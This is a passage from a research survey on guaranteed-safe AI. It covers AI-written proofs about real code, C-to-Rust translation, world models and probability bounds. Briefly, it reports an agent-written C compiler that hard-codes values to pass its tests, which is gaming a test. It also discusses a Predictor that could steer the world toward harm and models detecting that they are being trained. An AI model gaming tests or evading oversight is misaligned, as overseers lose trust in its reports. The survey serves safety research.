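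The Red Team's failures are only test results, and the team might have succeeded with six more weeks. The proofs rule out particular attacks permanently, but only if their assumptions hold. For example, engineers proved that the quadcopter eventually acts on every valid message it receives, but an attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives.

Fisher and colleagues concluded from the verified systems of the time that developers should write software and its proof together, because existing code is harder to verify, and should verify only the parts that the rest depends on. Both lessons reflect the amount of work proofs require, which AI has started to reduce.

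### AI-written proofs about real code

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the AI-assisted project closest to everyday use. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers are writing its new algorithms in Rust and verifying them in Lean:

1. An AI agent helps translate the published standard for an algorithm into Lean. The translation keeps the standard's structure, so that people can compare the two line by line. Lean can also run it, so engineers test it on the standard's official examples.
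2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. The programmers don't have to write it in any special way.
3. Agents write proofs that the translated code gives the same result as the specification for every valid input. Lean checks the proofs.
4. When the code changes, engineers regenerate the translation and rerun the proofs. If one fails, either the proof needs an update or the change has introduced a fault.

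Microsoft has released complete proofs for two algorithms: SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. Both run in preview builds of Windows. The method verifies code as programmers wrote it, which goes against Fisher and colleagues' first lesson. Verifying such code is easier in Rust than in C because Rust limits which parts of a program can change the same data. The proofs also cover versions of the code for different processors, although people still have to review small models of some processor instructions.

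An earlier experiment used AI for almost all of the work. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into a Lean version called lean-zip with little human guidance. The work took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long, according to AI Engineer (2026). The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit was included only to make the proof easier. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so part of the evidence that lean-zip works like zlib comes from zlib's own tests. The compression method is sequential and has a clear published standard, and de Moura acknowledges that a database or a distributed system would be harder.

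The effort needed for proofs has fallen most for small ones. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for the Zstandard compression format. The decoder relies on a table of states, and the proof shows, among other things, that every step leads to a valid entry. Several language models could prove this in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the table-building code first. The decoder is ten times slower than the standard one. ImperialViolet hoped to replace slow Lean functions with fast assembly code proved equivalent, but this worked only for tiny functions. A writer at zkSecurity has agents write assembly and its Lean proof together from the start.

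*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes more modest results from specialists at the company Runtime Verification in early 2026. They worked on code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, software that lets people check that a program ran correctly without rerunning it. The prover Aleph completed the proofs of two theorems about a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a check. One is that the function never exceeds the allowed maximum. The other is that it never overshoots the final size, but the formal statement covers only one of the function's two cases. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants and prove the harder algebra. When the translation tools couldn't handle a function, the team sometimes rewrote it in a simpler form, and a proof about the rewritten function applies to the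 original only if the two behave alike.

AI can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, decide what it should do and try to prove that it does. The agents found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But when agents infer a specification from the code, they may mistake a bug for intended behaviour and prove that the program meets a faulty specification.

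The five projects compare as follows:

| Project | What the proofs cover | Source of the specification | AI's part in the proofs | Time or cost | Use of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt | Two cryptographic algorithms | Public standards; agents helped with the Lean version and people reviewed it | Agents write and repair them | Not published | Preview builds of Windows |
| lean-zip | A compression library | Round-trip requirement, which AI formalized | Nearly all | About a week | Experiment |
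| Zstandard decoder | One table-building function | The programmer | All | 20 minutes and part of a $20 monthly subscription | Unpublished exercise |
| Plonky3 and RISC Zero | Eight pieces of cryptographic code | Engineers, partly from existing Lean libraries | Two theorems | Not published | Production systems |
| Lean Squad | Over 1,200 theorems about three codebases | AI | All | Almost no human labour | Existing projects |

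Results for concurrent software are further from use. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, a 2026 paper, reports that a general coding agent proved every lemma it was given from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, without intervention from a human expert. Those proofs are among the most demanding in software verification, but experts had already stated the lemmas and proved them once. Someone also still has to apply Iris to a real program. For distributed systems, de Moura reports that Claude can find, within minutes, most of the invariants needed to verify simple protocols.

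Compilers show how much faster AI can write software than verify it. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux but has no proof of correctness, and de Moura says it hard-codes values to pass its tests. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has only 42,000 lines of code and proof combined.

For operating-system components, the evidence is mostly benchmark scores or weaker guarantees. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems. The best agent solved over 80% of them. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents agents that check systems code that has no specification. The agents propose what each function should do, and a solver looks for violations in runs up to a fixed length. This method finds real defects but can't rule out failures in longer runs.

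Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a more ambitious test now under way. Signal Shot is a joint project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Its partners are Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, represented by Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the position paper.

### Translating C to Rust

Programs in C can easily read or write the wrong part of memory. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems to such faults in C and C++. Rust's compiler rejects programs that could have them, unless the programmer marks a passage as "unsafe". But rewriting old software by hand is expensive, at about $1,000 a line according to one industry estimate that Wallach cites.

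DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a programme to automate the translation of C into Rust of the quality a skilled Rust programmer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025. One of them, from four universities, received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Early in the programme, Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, reported that the teams had been given only small, purpose-written programs and that it was too soon to rank them.

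By August 2026 there were results on larger programs. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool, which uses a language model to translate one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the others depend on. The tool connects each new piece to the remaining C code and runs the tests. If the piece fails, the model translates it again. On a TRACTOR set of 80 projects, each with 150 to 3,000 lines, 75 translations passed all their tests.

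Arvinte and Cornelius also translated into Rust a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for managing versions of files. The code was about 112,000 lines of C, which they translated in about 4,600 pieces at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. They left out its tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. The Rust version compiled with no unsafe passages, but some commands crashed immediately, partly because the translation compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. It took eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use to get one crashing command working correctly and to run the program's benchmark script.

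The Rust compiler guarantees memory safety for the translated code if the compiler and the libraries are sound. Only tests provide evidence that the program still does the same job, and they rank no higher than V5. AI can write more tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 C libraries, and the tests covered a median of 91% of the branches, the different paths a program can take at each decision point.

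Some teams want to prove that translated code is equivalent to the original. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a TRACTOR project with a separate component, CLEAR, that is meant to guarantee correct translation. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, both proof languages, with proofs that the translations are correct. This took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. People had to define a correct translation only once, because the same definition applies to every statement. This approach suits C less well because C leaves the effect of some operations undefined, so there may be no original behaviour to preserve.

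### The position paper's software examples

Dalrymple and colleagues give a code-translation example in which the new program must be equivalent to the old one and free of specified kinds of vulnerability. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

These two requirements can conflict. Wallach gives the example of a small C program that checks a password. It copies whatever the user types into a space for eight characters, and a longer input can overwrite the record of whether the password was right. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this fault, which makes the translation better than the original but not equivalent to it.

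Requiring equivalence only for inputs that fit the space would exclude the correct password, the one input that should be accepted. The password has eight characters, and the marker that C adds at the end of any text makes it too long. Because the proof would not cover this case, somebody has to decide what the program was meant to do.

That decision is central to another of the paper's examples, in which AI replaces old infrastructure software with verified versions. The AI infers the intended function from the old code and settles the details with the people who depend on it. lean-zip is the closest result so far. SymCrypt also aims for verified infrastructure, but its engineers write new code. In both cases, public standards already described what the software should do, so the hardest part of the example was largely done in advance. Much old software has no such document. Lean Squad's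 agents come closer to inferring the intended function, but they skip the discussions with users that the example calls for.

### Attacks that go around the proof

An attacker can get around a proof by finding a weakness in the hardware, in an unverified part or in an assumption. The blogger kirancodes tested this on lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. After removing the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs in about 19 hours.

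It found no memory faults in the verified code but two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which has no theorems, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need to run. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as the largest number the computer can store. When the runtime added 24 to this number, the result exceeded the maximum and wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. Proofs about lean-zip couldn't prevent this because they assume that the runtime works.

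Specifications and proofs can also be wrong. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the formal specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a specification of multiplication that made other proofs unsound. An error like this doesn't necessarily make the program wrong, but it removes the reason to trust the program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines how insecure code can pass as verified.

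Hardware can leak secrets even when software has no bugs. Wallach points out that rewriting every C program in safe Rust wouldn't stop attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Compilers can cause similar leaks. Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, because differences in timing could reveal the key. Bhargavan, who works on libcrux, warns that a compiler may reintroduce these differences, and says that libcrux has no proof that this won't happen.

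Bhargavan replies that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. HACL\*'s record supports this. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the code to different computers. CompCert has a similar record. Fisher and colleagues describe a tool that found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. The only bugs it found in CompCert were in a part that was unverified at the time and in the hardware model.

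Another reply is that writing a proof requires developers to state their assumptions, which others can then examine. This helps only if the assumptions are easy to find. Kobeissi compared the two libraries with verified cryptography from Amazon and found the same types of failure, but the developers differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had verified. For each verified function, Microsoft generates a page listing its conditions and remaining assumptions. Bhargavan began revising libcrux's documentation in February 2026.

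The evidence for the first reply is strong if the aim is fewer bugs, but weaker if the aim is to put a number on the risk, such as a one in ten thousand chance of harm, because nobody knows how likely it is that some assumption is false. AI also makes false assumptions easier to exploit, as the search of lean-zip shows. HACMS partly addresses this problem, since its engineers assumed that attackers would compromise some components and proved that the damage couldn't spread. The framework could treat an untrusted AI the same way, but the hardware and the barrier around the AI would still have to work as modelled.

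Verified software such as HACL\* and seL4 had reached the deployment grade before 2024, but people had written the proofs. AI-written proofs about production code were at the prototype grade at the end of 2025. Provers such as Aristotle were available, but de Moura wrote in February 2026 that, until recently, nobody had demonstrated such proofs. They are now at the demonstration grade for small, sequential components with a published standard. SymCrypt will reach the deployment grade when its verified code moves from preview builds into ordinary releases of Windows. C-to-Rust translation is at the prototype grade because Intel's tool is open source but has only tests as evidence that the Rust code is equivalent to the C. A proof of equivalence for a substantial C program would be a new result, as would an AI-written proof about a large concurrent system that stays valid while developers keep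 changing the code.

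## World models and probabilistic modelling tools

To prove that a compression program returns the original data, engineers need only a small model of its surroundings, covering which inputs can arrive and how the processor behaves. Proving that a robot won't hurt the person it is helping to dress also requires modelling the coat, the camera and the person. Engineers have long built such models to predict how a system will behave, but guaranteed-safe AI also needs them to support a proof that the system is safe.

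### What a world model has to provide

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that leaving detail out of a world model can make proofs easier, but may also make its predictions less accurate. The model should also meet some requirements that a forecaster could ignore:

- People can read its assumptions and see where they stop applying, so that they can audit the model in advance or monitor it while the system runs.
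- It represents both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty.
- A verifier can draw conclusions about every future that the model allows. A simulation shows only one future per run.

Researchers also use the name "world model" for neural networks that learn to predict the next frame of a video or game. On the position paper's scale, these are black-box simulators (W1). *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Diamond, a network that trained on almost 100 hours of observations but still sometimes predicted that a player could walk through a wall or teleport. An auditor could look for the rule behind such an error in a readable model and correct it, but a neural network has no such rule, so the auditor can only keep testing. W1 simulators are still useful for training controllers cheaply.

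At the other end of the scale, W4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness with three ingredients: the detailed dynamics $f$, the simplified dynamics $g$, and a relation $a$ that links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

$$f \mathbin{;} a \;\preceq\; a \mathbin{;} g$$

The left side takes a step in the real system and then simplifies the result, while the right side simplifies first and then takes a step in the model. The right side must include every outcome possible on the left. Suppose a model describes a 100-litre tank only as "normal" or "overflowing". A normal tank might hold 90 litres, and 15 more would make it overflow, so a model in which normal tanks always stay normal is unsound. A model in which they may stay normal or overflow is sound but less precise,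 and a proof that uses it may fail even when the real system is safe.

### Programs that define probabilities

A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution. This one describes a water pump and its alarm, where `flip(p)` is true with probability p:

`pump_failed = flip(0.01)`

`alarm = flip(0.95) if pump_failed else flip(0.02)`

Running the program produces imaginary days on which the pump works or fails. Inference goes the other way, from what someone has observed to what probably caused it. If the alarm sounds, the probability that the pump has failed is

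$$\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.01\times 0.95+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 32\%$$

This assumes that engineers know the pump's failure rate. If they know only that it lies between 0.5% and 2%, and have no reason to favour any value in that range, the answer lies between 19% and 49%. A guarantee has to hold across the whole range, so the relevant figure for safety is usually 49%.

Realistic programs have too many possible runs to add up this way, so inference tools sample some of them. One common method, sequential Monte Carlo, runs many copies of the program in parallel. As evidence arrives, it drops copies that fit it badly and duplicates those that fit well. The estimate approaches the right answer as the number of copies grows, which puts the method at V6, below the level of a strong guarantee.

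Several probabilistic modelling tools are mature. Gen, which began at MIT, lets users write a model as ordinary code and then choose or design the inference method. GenJAX is a version of Gen that runs on graphics processors. Scenic is a language for describing scenes, such as a junction with parked cars and a cyclist, from which a simulator can draw random examples for testing a vehicle. Dalrymple and colleagues regard probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models and cite hand-written models of aircraft, self-driving cars, epidemics and particle physics. The main gap for guaranteed-safe AI is that a probabilistic program normally defines one distribution, whereas representing Knightian uncertainty requires a set of them.

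### Linking models of different types

A real system rarely fits one type of model, so ULTIMATE, a tool from the University of York, connects several. In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) explain that it builds on probabilistic model checking. In this method, software calculates the probability of an event from a whole model of states and transitions, without sampling runs.

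Their main example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. It has four models:

- Picking up the coat. The robot has 90 seconds and may retry if it fails.
- Monitoring the user. One classifier judges quickly whether the user is content, and another does so more slowly but more accurately.
- Controlling the monitor. This part decides how often to use each classifier.
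- Dressing. The robot can't observe the user's true state, and has to choose between dressing quickly and dressing slowly.

In the first model, for example, suppose an attempt to pick up the coat takes a minute on average, nine attempts in ten succeed, and the robot always retries. If the times between attempts are exponentially distributed, successes occur at an average rate of 0.9 per minute, or 1.35 per 90 seconds. The chance of at least one success within 90 seconds is then $1-e^{-1.35}$, or about 74%. ULTIMATE passes this probability to the dressing model.

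The second and third models depend on each other because the monitor's accuracy depends on how often it uses each classifier, and the controller sets those frequencies according to that accuracy. ULTIMATE turns such a loop into equations and solves them. For some types of model it can't write the equations out, so it searches for the values that come closest to satisfying them, which gives an estimate rather than a sound bound.

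| Case study | Linked models | Sample question | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dressing | 4 | Lowest achievable chance of failure | 3.1 seconds |
| Motion sensor and smart lighting | 2 | Chance of detecting a large object | 2.3 seconds |
| Two supervised robots | 3 | Expected number of failed robots | 0.03 seconds |
| Currency trading and disk power | 2 | Expected running time | 1.5 seconds |
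| Two robots crossing a 7 × 7 grid | 2 | Chances of arriving without a collision | 2.6 seconds |

These times show that the method is fast on small models. At least two researchers independently reviewed the specifications of the linked systems, and the team checked the models with several model checkers. Such reviews find mistakes in how a model is written. Carers and trials are needed to judge whether a real user would react to a fast robot as the model predicts, and W3 requires a full audit by experts such as these carers.

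The way ULTIMATE handles numbers also limits what it can guarantee. It can estimate a parameter from data, such as how long the robot took in earlier attempts, but it then treats the estimate as a single value. Calinescu and colleagues tried a range of values for several parameters, which is a partial substitute for representing Knightian uncertainty. The models also pass information to each other as summaries. In the motion-sensor example, the sensor model receives the share of an hour that the lights spend at each level. If the lights tend to be dim when an intruder arrives, this average doesn't show it.

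CatColab, from the Topos Institute, takes a different approach to combining models. Patterson announced it in *CatColab* (October 2024) as a way to make modelling languages based on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, more accessible. People can build models together in an online notebook. The model types include stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities that build up, such as the number of infected people, and the flows between them, and Petri nets, which show how events use up some items and produce others.

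One focus of recent CatColab releases has been combining models. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), from January, let users combine notebooks and added new analyses for Petri nets. *CatColab v0.5* (2026), from March, let users join Petri nets and reported 96 merged pull requests in 97 days. *CatColab v0.6* (2026), from June, let users join stock-flow diagrams. Users can now join models through shared variables in all of CatColab's modelling languages.

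Two models that share a variable keep more information than if one passes an average to the other. If an epidemic model and a hospital model share the number of infected people, a sudden peak in one appears in the other at the right moment. This is close to ARIA's target for its tooling. But combining models doesn't make each one accurate, and a stock-flow diagram without probabilities can't be used to set an upper bound on the probability of harm.

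### ARIA's common language

ULTIMATE and CatColab each handle several types of model. ARIA set out to define a common mathematical basis for all the types that safety proofs might need. It asked 22 theory project teams, including ULTIMATE's, to jointly design languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. They were meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation.

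Ammann says the definition should handle systems that change continuously as well as in steps, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It shouldn't require a finite list of states, since even a tank's temperature can take infinitely many values. The set of states need only be σ-compact, meaning a sequence of compact pieces can cover it. The positions and speeds of a finite number of moving parts meet this condition, because every combination fits inside a large enough box. The definition should also come with rules for combining models and a format that supports version control. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd introduced in 1970 and which led to SQL, the standard language for databases.

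The single definition was still a plan at the end of 2025. ARIA described it as the intended output that November, and ARIA's programme page still did in August 2026, but the definition itself had not appeared there. By then, 15 of the 22 projects meant to support it were active and 7 had closed, including "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", led from Edinburgh. The closed projects may simply have finished.

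The projects start from very different mathematics, including string diagrams, Petri nets, event structures, quantitative logic and type systems for random programs, which may help explain why a common definition is hard to agree on. The most usable output is ULTIMATE. The projects have also produced new theory, such as an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the projects, on combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system is stable.

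A team can write a world model without ARIA's language, as the York researchers did. The lack of such a language matters more when a guarantee has to cover several models that different experts wrote in different formalisms, because assumptions can get lost in each translation between them.

### Models written by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write adequate models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems. They suggest, among other options, having language models write probabilistic programs, and cite early work on this from 2023 by Lionel Wong and others. People can read a program, unlike the weights of a neural network. They expect the accuracy of these programs to be one of the main difficulties.

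PoE-World gives an idea of how accurate such programs were in 2025. It learns the rules of a video game in four steps:

1. Someone plays for less than a minute. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects, with their positions and speeds.
2. A language model reads short stretches of the game and writes hundreds of small Python programs. Each describes one rule, for example that a player who touches a skull dies.
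3. An optimizer gives each program a weight that reflects how much it helps to predict the demonstration, and removes programs with very low weights.
4. An agent plays the game using the model. The system repeats the earlier steps with the new data.

The model combines the programs' predictions by multiplying them:

$$p(\text{next frame})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(\text{next frame})^{\theta_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Suppose one program gives odds of 4 to 1 that the player will move rather than stay still, and another gives odds of 1 to 4. With equal weights they cancel out. If the second program has only half the weight of the first, its odds count as 1 to 2, and the combined odds are 2 to 1 that the player will move.

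Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. The model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code. On 1,000 random frames, it predicted the next frame correctly 31% of the time and got 76% of the attributes of moving objects right. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes the model as a single program, scored 10% and 58%. Its program had fewer than 100 lines and incorrectly let the player fly.

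An agent that planned with PoE-World's model reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged level it had never seen. Standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, never reached the key in 20 million steps. In Pong, the agent lost by about 12 points on average, whereas reinforcement learning with 20 million steps won by 17.

This is impressive for a model built from such a short demonstration, but several features that help it play would cause trouble in a safety proof:

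- The language model wrote ordinary programs without probabilities, because this worked better than asking for probabilistic ones. The system then added random noise around each prediction. The noise reflects a convenient formula, not knowledge of what can go wrong.
- The model treats each attribute of each object as independent of the others, given the history. If a safety model treated two backup pumps this way, and each fails 1% of the time, it would put the chance of both failing at 1 in 10,000. If the same power cut stops both, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100.
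- The system also learns hard constraints that rule out scenes it considers physically impossible. These raised the number of successful attempts from 2 to 5 in the original game. But a wrong constraint removes a future that could really happen, which is exactly what a sound abstraction may not do.

The input also took human work because the standard object detector was unreliable and the researchers had to adapt it by hand for each game. This is why they tested only two. They examined the programs and compared them with the games' mechanics, but this is much less than the full audit W3 requires. Auditing 4,000 lines about a game whose rules people already know would be feasible, but for a hospital or a power grid, the auditors would also need evidence that each rule is true.

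### Bengio's Scientist AI

A model can also be learned from data instead of written as code. Many machine-learning systems are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, partly because they settle on one explanation of the data. Suppose a valve has stuck only on cold nights. The cause could be the cold or something else that happens at night. A system that settles on the cold will predict with confidence that the valve won't stick on a warm night. Bayesian inference keeps both explanations, weighted by how plausible they are, so it still assigns some risk to a warm night.

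Exact Bayesian inference over all theories normally takes far too much computation, so its practical use depends on how well a system can approximate it. The nonprofit LawZero is building one such system, Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio conceived. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the system's central component, the Predictor. The Predictor receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

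The Predictor's training data must first go through "contextualization", which separates facts from claims. Measurements and proved theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. *The Scientist AI*, a March 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet full of text saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat this, whereas the Predictor should learn only that many people say so.

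A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and causal explanations, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make fragments of a causal world model explicit, so that people can inspect them. The approach would rate W2 on the position paper's scale, or W4 if the models passed additional checks.

The most detailed technical result so far concerns whether the Predictor itself could be dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. They prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes harm above a chosen threshold despite a safety filter.

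The argument relies on dangerous Predictors being rare. To steer the world towards some harm, a Predictor would have to understate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. If 50 answers all had to be wrong in the same direction, and each had an independent 50% chance of being so, the probability would be about 1 in a quadrillion. Real errors aren't independent, since one false belief can distort many answers at once, so the theorem needs assumptions about how training distributes Predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous ones should be rare, but an experiment would be better evidence.

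The filter uses the Predictor's own forecasts. In LawZero's example, the question is whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. The formal version compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

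The theorem leaves out much of what a world model has to get right. It measures harm against the Bayesian posterior, the best conclusion from the available data, and not against reality. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the ideal Predictor will miss it. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper defines contextualization by a list of requirements but gives no algorithm for meeting them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe another open problem: training is meant to stop the Predictor from favouring self-fulfilling answers by using estimates of what would happen if it gave various answers, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that those estimates are accurate.

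How much the Bayesian approach helps also depends on the prior, the weight each theory has before any data arrive. If the prior favours the same shortcuts ordinary neural networks learn, so will the posterior. In that case, training several ordinary networks and comparing them might work about as well. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that the design could be extended into a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Wiblin says in his introduction that critics doubt the design would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late.

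In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no tests of a trained Scientist AI, but it did list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is being trained. That question affects how far developers can trust a model's behaviour in training, but the experiment doesn't measure how accurate a world model is.

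### How small errors add up

Under the position paper's formula, a proof over $n$ steps supports at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ confidence, where $\epsilon$ limits the chance of a model error at each step. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million:

| Steps | Confidence | Running time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | Under 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 90% | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 12 days |

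A proof over 100,000 steps therefore supports only about 90% confidence, even though the proof is correct. To run for a year at one step per second with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a model error, the controller would need a model that errs at most about once in 300 billion steps.

Testing alone can't establish accuracy like that. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in a million, engineers need about 3 million independent test steps without an error. For the year-long controller, they would need about 30,000 years of error-free operation. More test sites would shorten the wait, but most of the confidence would have to come from other sources, such as physical laws already tested in many other settings.

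PoE-World's 31% accuracy and the error rate in a safety proof measure different things. In a safety proof, a model is wrong if it rules out something that then happens or gives an outcome the wrong probability. A model that predicts a 60% chance of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry. A cautious model that allows for many outcomes can therefore have a low error rate even if it rarely predicts the exact one.

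The formula is also pessimistic in treating any model error as if it could break the guarantee. Most errors may be harmless. For the rest, Ammann's plans include monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the model, and backup controllers that can take over. These safeguards work only if the discrepancy shows up before the damage is done.

In another respect, the formula may be too optimistic. The limit $\epsilon$ has to hold in the situations that the AI brings about. An AI that searches for plans with high scores in the model will tend to find plans that the model scores too highly. Errors that are one in a million in ordinary operation could then be common.

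### Can anyone model an open world?

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this way, because of chaotic dynamics and unpredictable people. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This keeps the guarantee accurate but may make it useless. If a model of traffic allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, no route is provably safe, so the car can't drive at all. Engineers can exclude some kinds of driving from the model, but they then need evidence that people don't drive that way.

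Their second reply is that an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if it could predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is a good argument that the information exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can put it into a form that people can audit and verifiers can use. Causing some kinds of damage may also take less understanding than preventing them.

The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is useful to auditors. But an approach with fewer or weaker assumptions might still be a better choice, so this reply doesn't show that explicit models are worth building.

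A more specific version of the objection is that the world model may need to understand software nearly as well as the AI does. To approve code the AI proposes to run, the model must distinguish harmless code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to block both. A model with that much understanding could be as hard to audit as the AI, and so slow to run that proving anything about it would be impractical.

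How much a world model must cover depends on the specification. To prove that a dam's gates never let the river exceed flood level, engineers need models of the gates, the river and the largest plausible inflow, but they don't have to predict the weather that causes the inflow. A model can also be much simpler than the AI it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than good play. The case for such models is convincing for limited properties of well-understood systems, where existing engineering supports it, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant whose advice could affect almost anything.

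ARIA's plans have moved in this direction. For models of climate, epidemics and economies, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency would make scientific models easier to trust and combine, but it couldn't establish that an AI's actions are safe.

### Grades by level

Hand-written models are the most advanced route. Aircraft designers and epidemiologists used them long before 2024, and where domain experts have audited the whole of a probabilistic model, W3 is already at the deployment grade. The newer tools are less far along:

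| Route | Tested on | Human review | Level | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTIMATE | Five systems, each with two to four linked models | At least two researchers | W3 if domain experts audit the models | Prototype |
| CatColab | Varies with the user | Varies with the user | Up to W3, for probabilistic models | Prototype |
| PoE-World | Two video games; over 4,000 lines for one | Its developers | W2 | Benchmark result |
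| Scientist AI | No listed test of a trained system | None yet | Aims at W2 | None yet |

The three grades in the table have not changed since the end of 2025. By then the York tool was open source, CatColab had a public version, and PoE-World's scores had been published. Work in 2026 has added features to CatColab and a safety theorem to Scientist AI. None of the four has produced a W4 model, and ARIA's common language, which was meant to make large audited models practical, is still being planned.

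## Proved probability bounds for systems with neural networks

A world model describes what could happen. Somebody still has to prove how likely harm is when a particular AI system acts in that world, and the system usually contains a neural network. At V9, the verifier produces a number $\delta$ and a proof that

$$\Pr(\text{the system breaks its specification})\le\delta$$

for every starting condition and every probability distribution that the world model allows. If the model is right, the true probability may be far below $\delta$ but can't be above it.

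This bound covers the network together with the machine it controls and their surroundings. Most existing proofs about neural networks cover only the network.

### Proofs about the network alone

The most common property to prove is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For example, a proof might show that a classifier still recognises a stop sign when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. There are too many altered pictures to try one by one, so the verifier works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains each neuron's value for all of them.

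These ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges computes a range of −1 to 1. If it treats values below and above 0.5 as separate cases, the range narrows to −0.5 to 0.5. It keeps splitting cases until it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The best verifiers also track how neurons depend on each other, so they need fewer splits.

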